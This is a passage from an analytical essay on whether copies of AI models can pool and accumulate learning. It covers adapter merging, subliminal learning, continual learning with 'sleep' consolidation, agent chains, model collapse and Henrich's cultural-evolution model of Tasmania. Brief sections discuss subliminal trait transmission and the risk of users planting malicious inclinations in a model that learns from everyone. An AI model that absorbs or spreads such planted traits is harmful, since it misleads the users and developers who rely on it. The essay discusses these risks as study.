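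Merging works poorly partly because there is too little room for what the separate copies learned. In *Compress then Merge* (2026), which proposes a better merging method, the strongest existing method for combining 16 image-recognition adapters into one scored 72.45, barely above the original model's 71.80 without any adapter. The same method scored 77.96 when the researchers did not compress the result back into a small adapter. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) gives a mathematical proof that merging has an upper limit, because each added model uses up some of a restricted space of useful weight changes. Adapters have less of this space than whole models, so results with adapters probably understate how well merging would work for the largest systems.

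### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Copies with a common origin may also pass on things that nobody meant to share. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model could transmit a preference through unrelated data, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, for example, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers, trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest, and asked the student for its favourite animal. Some students named the teacher's favourite far more often than they had before training.

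Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed mainly between models with the same starting weights. A plausible reason is that telling the teacher to love cats slightly changes which numbers it produces, and a student with the same starting weights can most easily imitate those numbers by shifting its own signals in the same direction. In a differently built student, the same shift would be unrelated to cats.

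But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent with a medium-sized adapter, but only to 10.3 percent with the largest. The effect vanished when they trained all the student's weights, and it weakened greatly when the opening instructions in the test differed from those in training. Their explanation may not apply to the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because Nief and colleagues worked with openly available models and OpenAI doesn't publish how it fine-tunes models for customers.

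Subliminal learning therefore gives little support to Hinton's argument. It shows that common starting weights can give models an extra way to pass on traits, but the trait passed on was a liking for an animal, and this happened only under the right settings. The finding is more relevant as a warning that pooling might spread unwanted traits. Patel asks how developers would stop a user from planting a malicious inclination in a model that learns from all its users.

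### Which objections to Hinton hold

Copies of a model can share what they learn even though, as the physicist who criticised Hinton in OhmyNews correctly said, different machines round their arithmetic differently. Copies that tolerate large differences in timing can also tolerate rounding errors. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained eight copies on two types of chip, with the slowest copies 18 percent behind the fastest, and then added further random variation in speed. The resulting model scored 55.3 on language tests and 37.0 on image tests, compared with 54.4 and 37.6 when all eight copies waited for each other.

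The physicist's worry about conflicting weight changes is closer to a real problem for specialist models trained separately. But Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the main problem is incompatible internal signals, and that opposite weight changes are at most a symptom.

The article's third technical objection is that networks would be too slow for copies around the world to share what they learn. DiLoCo has weakened this objection considerably by cutting the number of exchanges between copies 500-fold.

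Its most durable point is that someone has to filter jokes, mistakes and deliberate attempts to mislead out of users' conversations. Averaging and TIES cannot do this because they use only the sizes and directions of weight changes, so they combine false lessons in the same way as true ones.

### A test of merging at work

To settle the matter, researchers would start 1,000 copies of one capable model in 1,000 different jobs, each with tasks that people could score. The copies would learn on the job for a month. The researchers would then merge groups of 10, 100 and all 1,000, and repeat the experiment with merges every day and every week. For each job, they would calculate the share of the learning that survived:

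s = (merged score − original score) / (specialist's score − original score).

If the original model scored 40 on a job, the specialist 80 and the merged model 70, the merged model would have kept 75 percent of the specialist's gain. The researchers would also test the merged model on abilities the original already had and on jobs that no copy had done, where Yadav and colleagues' results suggest that merging may help most.

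They would also need a comparison with a single model trained on the records of all 1,000 jobs. Developers can pool experience this way even if merging fails, as Tesla does with data from its cars. Merging is useful only if it keeps nearly as much of what the copies learned while using less computation, or if customers refuse to share their records.

The most informative result would be how s changes with the number of copies, N, because N × s is the number of jobs' worth of learning the merged model keeps. If s stayed at 75 percent, the total would rise from 7.5 jobs with 10 copies to 750 with 1,000, and Patel's premise would hold. If s fell in inverse proportion to N, to 0.75 percent with 1,000 copies, the total would still be 7.5 jobs, and the extra 990 copies would add nothing.

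## Whether AI systems keep and build on what they learn in use

The test of merging assumes that each copy can spend a month learning on the job. AI products in late 2026 carry a lot of information from one session to the next, but they store nearly all of it as text outside the model. Developers update the model's weights less often, and people mostly decide what goes into each update.

### What products save between sessions

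When a chatbot remembers something about a user, a program has usually saved that fact in a database and added it to the context window. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Developers have made room for more such notes by lengthening the context window, which in some models holds 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels. They also use *retrieval*, in which a program searches a large collection of documents and gives the model only the passages that seem relevant.

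Companies also let AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, keep notes on their work. In May 2026 Anthropic previewed a feature called dreaming (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). At scheduled times, the system reviews the agents' past sessions and notes, picks out recurring mistakes and methods that several agents have settled on, and rewrites the notes. Customers can approve each change or let the system make it automatically. Most chatbots already summarize long conversations, but as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, that helps only one agent in one conversation. Dreaming gives each agent access to what the others have learned. The agents share this learning through text, whereas Hinton's copies share theirs by averaging their weight changes.

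The most striking evidence that keeping notes helps agents comes from Harvey, which makes legal software. Anthropic reports that completion rates in Harvey's own tests rose about sixfold once its agents could remember things like workarounds for awkward file types. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100 percent, the agents must have been failing at least five times out of six before. A few missing facts about file types could explain many of those failures. We can't tell from this result whether notes also make an agent better at legal reasoning.

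Consumer assistants are moving in the same direction. OpenAI introduced Dots on September 29, 2026. According to Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI*, each Dot has its own cloud computer, keeps working after the user leaves, and retains the context of ongoing projects. Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark are built around similar ideas. The limits of notes will matter more for these assistants, because an agent that works for months has far more to remember than a chatbot that answers one question.

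### What reaches the weights

Developers normally don't change a released model's weights until they train the next version. One good reason, according to Transformer, is that malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist if it learned from everyone's feedback. The computer scientist Yejin Choi adds that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps changing. Patel concludes that governments wanting to evaluate such models should inspect AI companies every month or quarter instead of concentrating on the moment before release.

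Some companies already retrain models on records of use. The business magazine Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees whose customers include Harvey and Nvidia. A customer connects an openly available model to its work software, and Trajectory's platform collects data on how well the model performs and retrains it automatically. The founders say people stay in control of the process. Each customer trains its own version, so what one company's model learns doesn't automatically reach another's.

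Even adding plain facts to the weights takes some effort. Researchers at Georgia Tech invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup. Their method, Synapse, uses one language model to write news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about these events, then trains a second model on them. Inc. Russia reports that Google's Gemma 3 scored 79.07 percent on questions about the events after this training, compared with 53.73 percent for a rival method. But the updated models were sometimes worse at exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and searching a database worked better for those.

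AI systems have also begun to edit weights directly, without training. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent by changing 0.016 percent of its weights. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* notes that Astra was fixing a known bug, and that the models it edited were thousands of times smaller. Two weeks later, another group reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited its own. The best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). But each session started from the original weights, so no gain built on an earlier one.

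Some people at the leading laboratories expected faster progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Near the end of that year, Google's best-known work on the problem was still research, with no announced product.

### Why new learning erases old

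The main technical obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Researchers first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models.

A network with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the network multiplies its two inputs by its weights and adds the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

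Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. It has learned to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1), and both weights are 1. A developer now trains it only on a new task, in which (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so only w₁ affects the output, and training raises w₁ from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new task right, but it outputs 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

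The network could have handled both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 would have given the correct answer to each. Training didn't reach those weights because the data no longer included the old task. If the developer had alternated between old and new examples, the weights would have moved towards 3 and −1.

One of the standard remedies is to continue training with some old examples mixed into the new material. A reader of the Transformer article correctly raises this option in response to its claim that developers have to retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. Mixing greatly reduces the cost of an update. If a developer adds 10 billion old tokens to 10 billion new ones, the update uses 0.05 percent as much text as training again on 40 trillion tokens. It is hard, however, to choose a sample of old data that protects everything the model could do before.

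Another remedy is to train only a small adapter. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and adds that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes.

The brain seems to avoid the problem by learning at two speeds. The hippocampus quickly stores new experiences in groups of cells that overlap relatively little. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, changes more slowly and extracts general patterns from those experiences. During sleep, the brain replays recent experiences and gradually transfers learning from the hippocampus to the neocortex.

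### A remedy modelled on sleep

Google researchers have tried to give language models something similar. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, proposed treating a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another. In Hope, the design they built on this idea, different blocks of weights change at different rates. A block that changes every C steps adds up the gradients from those steps and then makes one update:

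new weights = old weights − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_C)

Here g₁ to g_C are the gradients, and η sets the size of the change. If one block changes every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, the first changes ten times as often. The faster blocks adapt to recent text while the slower ones retain older knowledge.

When a fast block changes, it can still lose what it held. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, therefore add a period without new input, during which a four-step procedure moves the model's recent knowledge into a slower block.

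1. The training program calculates the fast block's next update but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block and freezes all the others.
3. It compares two versions of the model. The teacher is the model before the update. The student has the updated fast block and the new weights. The program trains only the new weights until the student's outputs resemble the teacher's.
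4. It applies the update to the fast block and clears the temporary weights that earlier sleeps had added there, so that it can use them again.

The new weights can be few because the program arranges them as two narrow matrices. If a layer works with lists of 4,096 numbers, a full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights. Two matrices 16 numbers wide have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, less than 1 percent as many. At 2 bits per weight, they could hold about 260,000 bits, as much as 87,000 tokens of ordinary text. In practice, developers would build these weights into the model at the start and keep them switched off until needed, so the model would eventually run out of spare weights.

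In the second stage of sleep, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, the model writes practice texts about the new material. Randomly chosen parts of the network contribute to the writing, to bring in knowledge that would not normally come up. The program selects the texts that seem most useful for training, along with a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If the copy does better on a test, the program rewards the model for writing that text, so over time the model learns to write better practice texts.

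Behrouz and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about passages it could no longer see. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on one passage or on 200.

| Training method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary training on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data | 46.7 | 43.2 |
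| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Sleep with dreaming | 48.9 | 46.2 |

The model learned almost nothing about the passages from ordinary training, and most of the improvement came from dreaming. Like Synapse, the method works largely because it exposes the model to the same facts in many different forms. With 200 passages, it answered about 29 more of the 974 questions correctly than SEAL did.

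A second experiment tested forgetting more directly. Models had to learn to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, two languages they had not seen in training. When a model that relied on its context window learned the languages in sequence, it lost most of what it had gained. The version of Hope with the most stages of consolidation did almost as well in sequence as when it learned each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning caused severe forgetting in at least one language.

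The evidence for learning new skills is weaker. On a set of visual puzzles, the sleep method succeeded 80 percent of the time and SEAL 72.5 percent, but the test had only eight puzzles, so the difference is less than one puzzle. Behrouz and colleagues also excluded puzzles that models could not solve under standard conditions.

Google promoted the method in a blog post on October 27, 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that Google did not report how much computing a sleep cycle requires, that nobody outside the team had replicated the results, and that the new facts came from documents, not conversations. The column argues that people can easily correct a mistake before a model consolidates it, but that removing one fact from the weights afterwards without damaging others remains an unsolved problem.

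Dreaming also needs a test to decide which practice texts helped. Developers can easily write one for facts in a passage, but writing one for an agent that manages an office is much harder, because nobody knows in advance which of the week's lessons will matter. Bing Liu, the author of a textbook on continual learning, made a related criticism of Nested Learning, telling Transformer that it still relied on people to supply neatly packaged data and was probably just making models "forget a little bit less". Behrouz himself doubted that Nested Learning would be enough.

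Lee, McLeish and colleagues are also working on the same transfer from context to weights. In their similarly titled paper, *Language Models Need Sleep*, a model goes over its recent context several times and converts it into fast-changing weights before clearing the cache.

### Whether notes could be enough

If notes worked well enough, developers could do without most of this. In August 2026, Patel returned to his saxophone example to argue that notes will not be enough. He says that even with notes from an infinite line of earlier students, a beginner could not play well on the first try, because at some point the experience has to get into the brain.

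Patel is surely right about learning the saxophone, but a language model given a new job is rarely a complete beginner. Harvey's agents lacked facts about files and tools, but they could presumably already draft legal documents. The earlier example of a model choosing among 16 methods shows that a few bits of information can be enough when a learner is already close to succeeding. Notes should therefore work well for local facts and preferences, but badly for skills the model doesn't have. How much notes can improve AI depends on how much of a typical job falls into each category, which nobody has measured.

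Longer context windows could help with the first kind. A window of 2 million tokens holds about 6 million bits at 3 bits per token, which is enough for one copy's notes on months of work but far too little for the full experience of many copies. Together, 10,000 copies might gather 30 billion bits, which the system would have to compress 5,000-fold to fit into one window. Retrieval removes this limit on storage, because the system can keep the whole record and look up what it needs. That works for a customer's preferred invoice format, but less well for a skill that depends on small lessons from thousands of cases, since no single search would find them all.

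A stronger reply to Patel is that developers can train each new model on records of its predecessor's work, as Trajectory does on a small scale and as a co-author of *AI 2027* proposed doing every week or every day. In Patel's comparison, each student would then inherit the practice of the one before. Because this puts the experience into the weights, the reply concedes his main point, but it denies that a single copy must learn continuously. A model still cannot benefit from its own experience until the next update.

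Other critics doubt that continual learning is the main limit. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that models could transform the world even if they stayed at about their current level and never learned continually. Both wrote before Patel's August essay, in response to the wider debate he had helped to start. Mowshowitz's point is compatible with Patel's, since a technology can have huge effects without being able to learn a whole job. Lambert's prediction has little support so far from the studies of learning efficiency.

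Even if continual learning works, the cost of running models will affect whether each copy gets its own weights. A processor can use one set of weights to answer many requests at once, which is much cheaper than loading different weights for each user. Patel estimates that for a model such as DeepSeek V3, a company needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use its hardware efficiently. A large firm might generate that many, but one person running a personal version might need over 100 times as much computation per answer. Small adapters would reduce this extra computation. Without them, companies will have a strong reason to keep many users on the same weights, and will then need a way to pool what the model learns from all of them.

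### Knowledge passed down a chain of agents

For knowledge to accumulate, agents must save what they learn and later agents must add to it. Cook and colleagues reported in 2024 that this can happen in simple simulated tasks. Successive generations of agents that balanced learning from predecessors with learning for themselves did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime.

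Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, studied how knowledge accumulates through written advice. Their experiment is a fairly direct version of Patel's line of students. They used ten video games that show players only coloured squares. Players have to find out which squares are deadly, which they can push and how to win.

Their computer player considers many possible sets of rules and rates each by how well it explains both its own experience and the advice it has received:

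P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a possible set of rules, E is the player's experience and L is the advice. P(T) is how plausible the rules were at the start, with simpler rules rated more plausible. A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that someone who believed those rules would write that advice. For example, a player might think yellow squares are equally likely to be deadly or harmless. If someone who believes they are deadly is ten times as likely to write "avoid yellow" as someone who believes they are harmless, that message raises the player's confidence that they are deadly from 50 to 91 percent before it has touched one.

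Colas and colleagues compared three groups of 40 people. One group played without advice, one with advice from an earlier human player, and one with advice from the program. Each player had 15 lives to complete four levels. Advice helped both people and the program avoid risky moves and make important discoveries sooner, and it was also useful when passed between people and the program. In the chain experiment, ten copies of the program played one after another with only two lives each, and each left a message for the next. Colas and colleagues report that this advice helped knowledge pass from one copy to the next.

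These games are close to ideal for written advice, because a player who discovers the rules can write them down briefly. A game with five kinds of object has over 10²⁰ possible sets of rules, but identifying one of them takes only about 66 bits, less than a line of English. Saxophone playing is harder to teach in writing, because no short list of rules contains the skill. Even in these games, if a player leaves a discovery out of its message, the players after it in the chain have to make that discovery again.

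*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes POLIS, a system that combines written records with changes to the weights. Four different language models, with 1 to 4 billion weights each, solve mathematics problems that the system generates. The system keeps a solution only if the other three models all check and approve it. The models then rank the approved solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory. Once the models have collected 1,024 approved solutions, the system trains each model on them with a small adapter, and the cycle continues with problems adjusted to the models' ability.

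The models' average scores on four sets of test questions rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points. Zhuang also removed parts of the system one at a time. The first row of the table is the average of the four models' original scores.

| Version of POLIS | Average score |
|---|---|
| The four models before they interact | 41.5 |
| Complete system | 54.8 |
| Without the shared memory | 49.6 |
| Without ranking solutions by quality | 47.8 |
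| Without training the weights | 45.5 |
| Without checking by other models | 37.8 |

The system gained 13.3 points when it trained the weights but only 4 when it did not, so most of the improvement depended on storing the lessons in the weights. This supports Patel's view, at least for small models and mathematics. Without checking, the models scored lower than when they started, because they learned from one another's mistakes.

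Requiring unanimous approval filters out most wrong solutions if the checkers make their mistakes independently. Suppose half of all solutions are right, and each checker approves 90 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Three independent checkers will all approve 0.9³ = 73 percent of the right solutions but only 0.3³ = 2.7 percent of the wrong ones, so about 96 percent of the approved solutions are right. If all three always make the same mistakes, two of them add nothing, and only 75 percent of the approved solutions are right. Copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so a million copies may check each other less well than a few different models. Consistent with this, Zhuang found that mixed groups improved faster than uniform ones.

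The group itself accounts for only part of the improvement. Zhuang also tested several ways for each model to improve itself without a group, and the best of them raised the average to about 50.4, a gain about two-thirds as large as that from POLIS. Mathematics also suits this kind of accumulation unusually well, because a solution is right or wrong and other models can check the steps. Models with no experience of customers can't determine by discussion whether a customer will come back.

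### Loss when models learn from models

POLIS without its checkers has a problem similar to *model collapse*, which Shumailov and colleagues made widely known in 2024. They trained a language model on human text, trained the next model on text the first had written, and repeated this over several generations. The models got worse, and rare material tended to disappear first.

Part of the loss is simple bad luck in sampling. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this perfectly writes 1,000 documents for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

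0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent.

If that happens, the successor never learns about the disease and cannot pass that knowledge on. Common knowledge survives because it appears in so many documents. A small human group can likewise lose a rare craft when the only person who knows it dies without an apprentice.

Errors also build up in what survives. Suppose the first generation estimates an average, such as the typical height of a plant, from n measurements with variance σ². Its estimate has an error variance of σ²/n. If each later generation receives only n values generated around the previous estimate, with the same variance, it adds another σ²/n. The total after k generations is k × σ²/n, so after 100 generations the error variance is 100 times the original.

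The result is very different if each generation also keeps all the earlier data, including the real measurements. The error variance is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²),

which never exceeds 1.64 times the original, however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit for a simple class of models in 2024, and found in experiments that adding synthetic data to the original data avoided collapse where replacing it did not. Shumailov and colleagues had already found that keeping a tenth of the human data greatly reduced the damage. Model collapse is therefore a danger mainly for developers who throw away their original data or train on unchecked output.

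Agents at work are further protected because they collect new evidence. A record of which sales calls succeeded contains facts about real customers, even if an AI made the calls. The risk is greater when agents summarise earlier agents' summaries without going back to the record. Anthropic's dreaming could have this problem if it rewrote notes many times without checking them against the original sessions.

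### What would settle the question

People did much of the work in the experiments so far. They chose the games that Colas and colleagues' agents played. Zhuang picked a subject with easily checked answers and used a separate set of questions to control how hard the problems became. A convincing test would have to show AI systems accumulating knowledge in ordinary work, without anyone selecting the lessons.

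Researchers could give chains of 20 agents the same long-running job, such as managing a small online shop. Each agent would work for a month and then hand over to a fresh copy, which would inherit only what the system had saved by itself. Nobody would edit the notes, choose the training data or grade the agents' work. The agents would learn only from what happened in the shop. Some chains would pass on notes, some changed weights, and some both. In one comparison group, people would select the lessons to pass on, and in another, each agent would inherit nothing.

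The researchers would then test every agent on new problems from the same job. The toy calculation from the start, in which each generation keeps a share f of what it inherits and adds one unit, shows what to look for. After 20 generations the stock of knowledge is

(1 − f²⁰) / (1 − f).

If f is 0.5, the stock levels off at 2 units within a few generations. If f is 0.9, it reaches 8.8 and is close to its ceiling of 10. If f is 0.99, it reaches 18.2 and is still climbing steadily. Researchers could therefore work out from the shape of the curve how much the agents lose at each handover, provided later lessons are about as hard to learn as earlier ones.

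Halfway through, the researchers should change something important, such as what customers want. Agents that accumulate useful knowledge would then have to discard lessons that no longer apply, while a system that only collects notes would keep them. If the unedited chains kept improving after the change and performed nearly as well as the chains whose lessons people selected, agents would be accumulating knowledge without human curation. If the unedited chains levelled off after a few handovers while the curated chains kept improving, accumulation would still depend on people selecting the lessons.

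## What cultural transmission explains about human progress

Experiments with chains of AI agents have run for about ten handovers, but people have passed on knowledge for thousands of generations. Human history is the only long record of knowledge that kept growing. Pope and Kulveit both base arguments about AI on that history, but they disagree about what made the growth possible.

### What genes can carry

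Every animal inherits information through its genes. The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can be one of four kinds. At 2 bits each, they can hold at most

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes.

A brain with 100 trillion synapses has about 17,000 of them for every bit in the genome. Just listing which of the brain's roughly 86 billion nerve cells each synapse leads to would take 36 bits per synapse, for a total of 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Genes can therefore supply only general rules for growing a brain, and experience and chance have to settle most of the details.

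The genome passes a lot of information from one generation to the next, but little of it is new. A person speaking at 13 bits per second would need nearly 15 years to recite its 6 billion bits, yet any two people have the same base pair at about 999 of every 1,000 positions.

Natural selection also changes the message slowly. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a genetic variant that gives its carriers 1 percent more surviving children. In the simplest case, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1 percent each generation. For the variant to reach 999 people in 1,000, that ratio has to grow about a millionfold:

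ln 1,000,000 / ln 1.01 ≈ 1,390 generations, or about 28,000 years.

Many variants can spread at once, but a parent cannot use any of them to pass on something learned last week.

### A model of learning from the best

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) gives a formula for the link between connected minds and inventiveness, an idea Patel later borrowed. In the model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or a useful mistake.

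The model describes this with two numbers. The most common shortfall is a, and b measures how widely the learners' results vary. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its average lies 0.577b above its peak, so the average learner ends up a − 0.577b below the teacher. The best of N learners stands, on average, b ln N above the average learner, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next generation then copies that person. In each round, the group gains b ln N by choosing the best teacher and loses a − 0.577b in copying:

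change in average skill = b ln N − (a − 0.577b) = b(0.577 + ln N) − a.

Suppose the skill is making fishing nets, measured by how many fish each net catches in a day, with a = 7 and b = 1. In a group of 1,000 learners, the best net catches 6.9 more fish than the average net. The next generation's average is 6.4 fish below that best catch, so the average rises by 0.5 fish per generation. In a group of 100, the best net catches only 4.6 more fish than the average net, so the average falls by 1.8 fish per generation.

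Setting the change to zero gives the smallest group that can keep a skill from declining:

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577).

The threshold is about 616 people when a/b = 7 and about 19 when a/b = 3.5, so doubling the difficulty of a skill can multiply the number of people needed to sustain it more than thirtyfold. At the threshold, the chance that at least one learner in a generation surpasses the teacher is 43 percent.

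| Learners | Change per round, a/b = 7 | a/b = 3.5 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4.1b | −0.6b | 2.9b |
| 100 | −1.8b | 1.7b | 5.2b |
| 1,000 | 0.5b | 4.0b | 7.5b |
| 10,000 | 2.8b | 6.3b | 9.8b |
| 1,000,000 | 7.4b | 10.9b | 14.4b |

More varied results help the group because they raise the chance that someone will do better than the teacher. If every learner makes the same mistakes, b is small and even a large group declines. The model also explains why a lost skill can stay lost. A gifted individual may rediscover it, but in a small group the pupils copy it imperfectly and it is soon lost again.

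Henrich wrote about people, so applying his formula to AI copies goes beyond his claims. Copying a weights file exactly introduces no loss or variation, so a and b are both zero, and the formula gives no change however many copies there are.

If copies vary in what they learn, and developers then duplicate the best of them without loss, a is zero but b is not. N* then falls below one, so the threshold disappears. The gain still grows only with the logarithm of N. A hundredfold increase in copies, from 10,000 to a million, raises the gain from 9.8b to 14.4b, or about 1.5 times.

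This gain is small because it comes from keeping one learner's result and discarding everyone else's. It is a fair estimate for a developer who runs many variants of a model and clones the best one. Merging is meant to keep what all the variants learned, so it could produce a much larger gain if it worked well.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich developed the model to explain the archaeology of Tasmania. People reached Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the two were connected by land. Rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, barbed spears and boomerangs.

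Tasmanians stopped making some things that their ancestors had made. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared at around the same time, although fish had apparently been an important food. Meanwhile, stone tools got slightly better.

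Henrich argues that isolation reduced the number of people who could learn from one another. That number fell below the threshold for harder skills but stayed above the threshold for easier ones, which kept improving. The model assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so the difference comes entirely from group size.

Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of contact. He leaves out children and some older people, assumes that men and women did different work, and arrives at a pool of 800 to 1,000 learners for any one skill. In one of his illustrations, the pool shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000. His formula implies that 4,000 people can sustain skills with a/b up to 8.9 and 1,000 can sustain them up to 7.5, so only skills between those values would switch from improving to declining. Nobody has measured a and b for making bone tools or nets, so we don't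 know whether these skills fall in this fairly narrow range. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate the values by experiment.

Comparisons with other societies count against the idea that the Tasmanians gave up tools mainly because they were not worth the trouble in their climate. Henrich compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, where the climate is similar but colder. People there made bows, nets, sewn canoes and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to produce. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, some 5,500 people on two islands with little contact with Australia, tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples. However, isolated societies may also differ from connected ones in other ways, which limits what these comparisons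 can show.

### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticized both the model and the evidence. They objected that learners in Henrich's model always find and copy the most skilled person, whereas studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. When they simulated learning only from parents, larger groups had no advantage. Larger groups also had no advantage when learners copied whatever was most common, and when learners copied people at random, larger groups had an advantage only within a certain range of sizes.

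They also question whether a group that loses its best net-makers must turn to a simpler skill. People could instead practise longer, trade with neighbours or accept a smaller catch. The possibility of practising longer is a strong objection, because the formula treats the loss in copying as fixed, but people can reduce it by spending more time on a skill they value.

Vaesen and colleagues argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. A person could make one by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and learned long repertoires of songs and dances, all of which seem harder. Henrich's model does not explain why a group would lose an easy skill and keep harder ones.

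Some of this disagreement is about how to describe the same objects. Vaesen and colleagues credit the Tasmanians with seaworthy bark canoes, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women often had to pull while swimming beside them. Henrich acknowledges that the fish bones are also uncertain evidence, since they may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals. He argues that even if they did, the alternative explanations would still have to account for why people on a rich coast never took up fishing.

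Vaesen and colleagues then reviewed eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Two found that larger groups had more complex tools. The other six did not, and four of those linked complexity only to environmental risk, such as the danger of food running out. The same four researchers broadened their criticism in *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016).

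Nine supporters of the population-size theory replied later that year. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, pointed out that the 2004 paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If learners copy the best person a share p of the time and their parents otherwise, the equation becomes

change in average skill = p[b(0.577 + ln N) − a].

Learning from parents then slows progress or decline but does not change the threshold. Population size stops mattering only if p is exactly zero, which is the case Vaesen and colleagues simulated.

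That conclusion depends on children copying their parents without any average loss, since the equation gives no decline when p is zero. If they instead lose as much as anyone else, what happens to the skill in the long run depends mainly on how many learners copy the best person. With a/b = 7, a group might need up to 1,230 people instead of 616 if half the learners copy the best person, and up to 12,300 if a twentieth do. Population size still matters, but the threshold is less certain than it appears from the formula.

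Henrich and colleagues also cite evidence that people in small societies learn first from their parents and later from others who do better. Aka foragers in Central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans. Henrich and colleagues also list later models, with quite different assumptions, in which larger or better-connected groups still accumulate more knowledge. Laboratory experiments with groups of different sizes have produced similar results.

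They reply that the failed tests should have counted the people who share what they know, not the census population. A small band in close touch with its neighbours may share knowledge with a very large number of people. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers measure contact as well. The logarithm also makes large effects unlikely. A tenfold increase in population raises the hardest sustainable a/b by only 2.3, which a comparison of a few dozen societies with different climates and foods could easily miss.

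Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and stressed that little in the theory depended on one case. The general link between how connected learners are and how much skill they accumulate has wider support, but Tasmania is much weaker evidence for it than readers might expect from the model's fame.

### When small gains in fidelity are decisive

In Henrich's model, a large enough group can make up for poor copying. In a 2012 model by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, however, the quality of copying was decisive. Their simulated groups could invent, modify, combine or lose traits. Small increases in copying accuracy were enough to start cumulative growth. The rate of completely new inventions hardly mattered, while combining existing traits contributed more.

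A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. As before, each generation keeps a share f of its knowledge and discovers one unit. Now let it also combine what it already has, which adds 0.001K² units when the stock is K:

new stock = fK + 1 + 0.001K².

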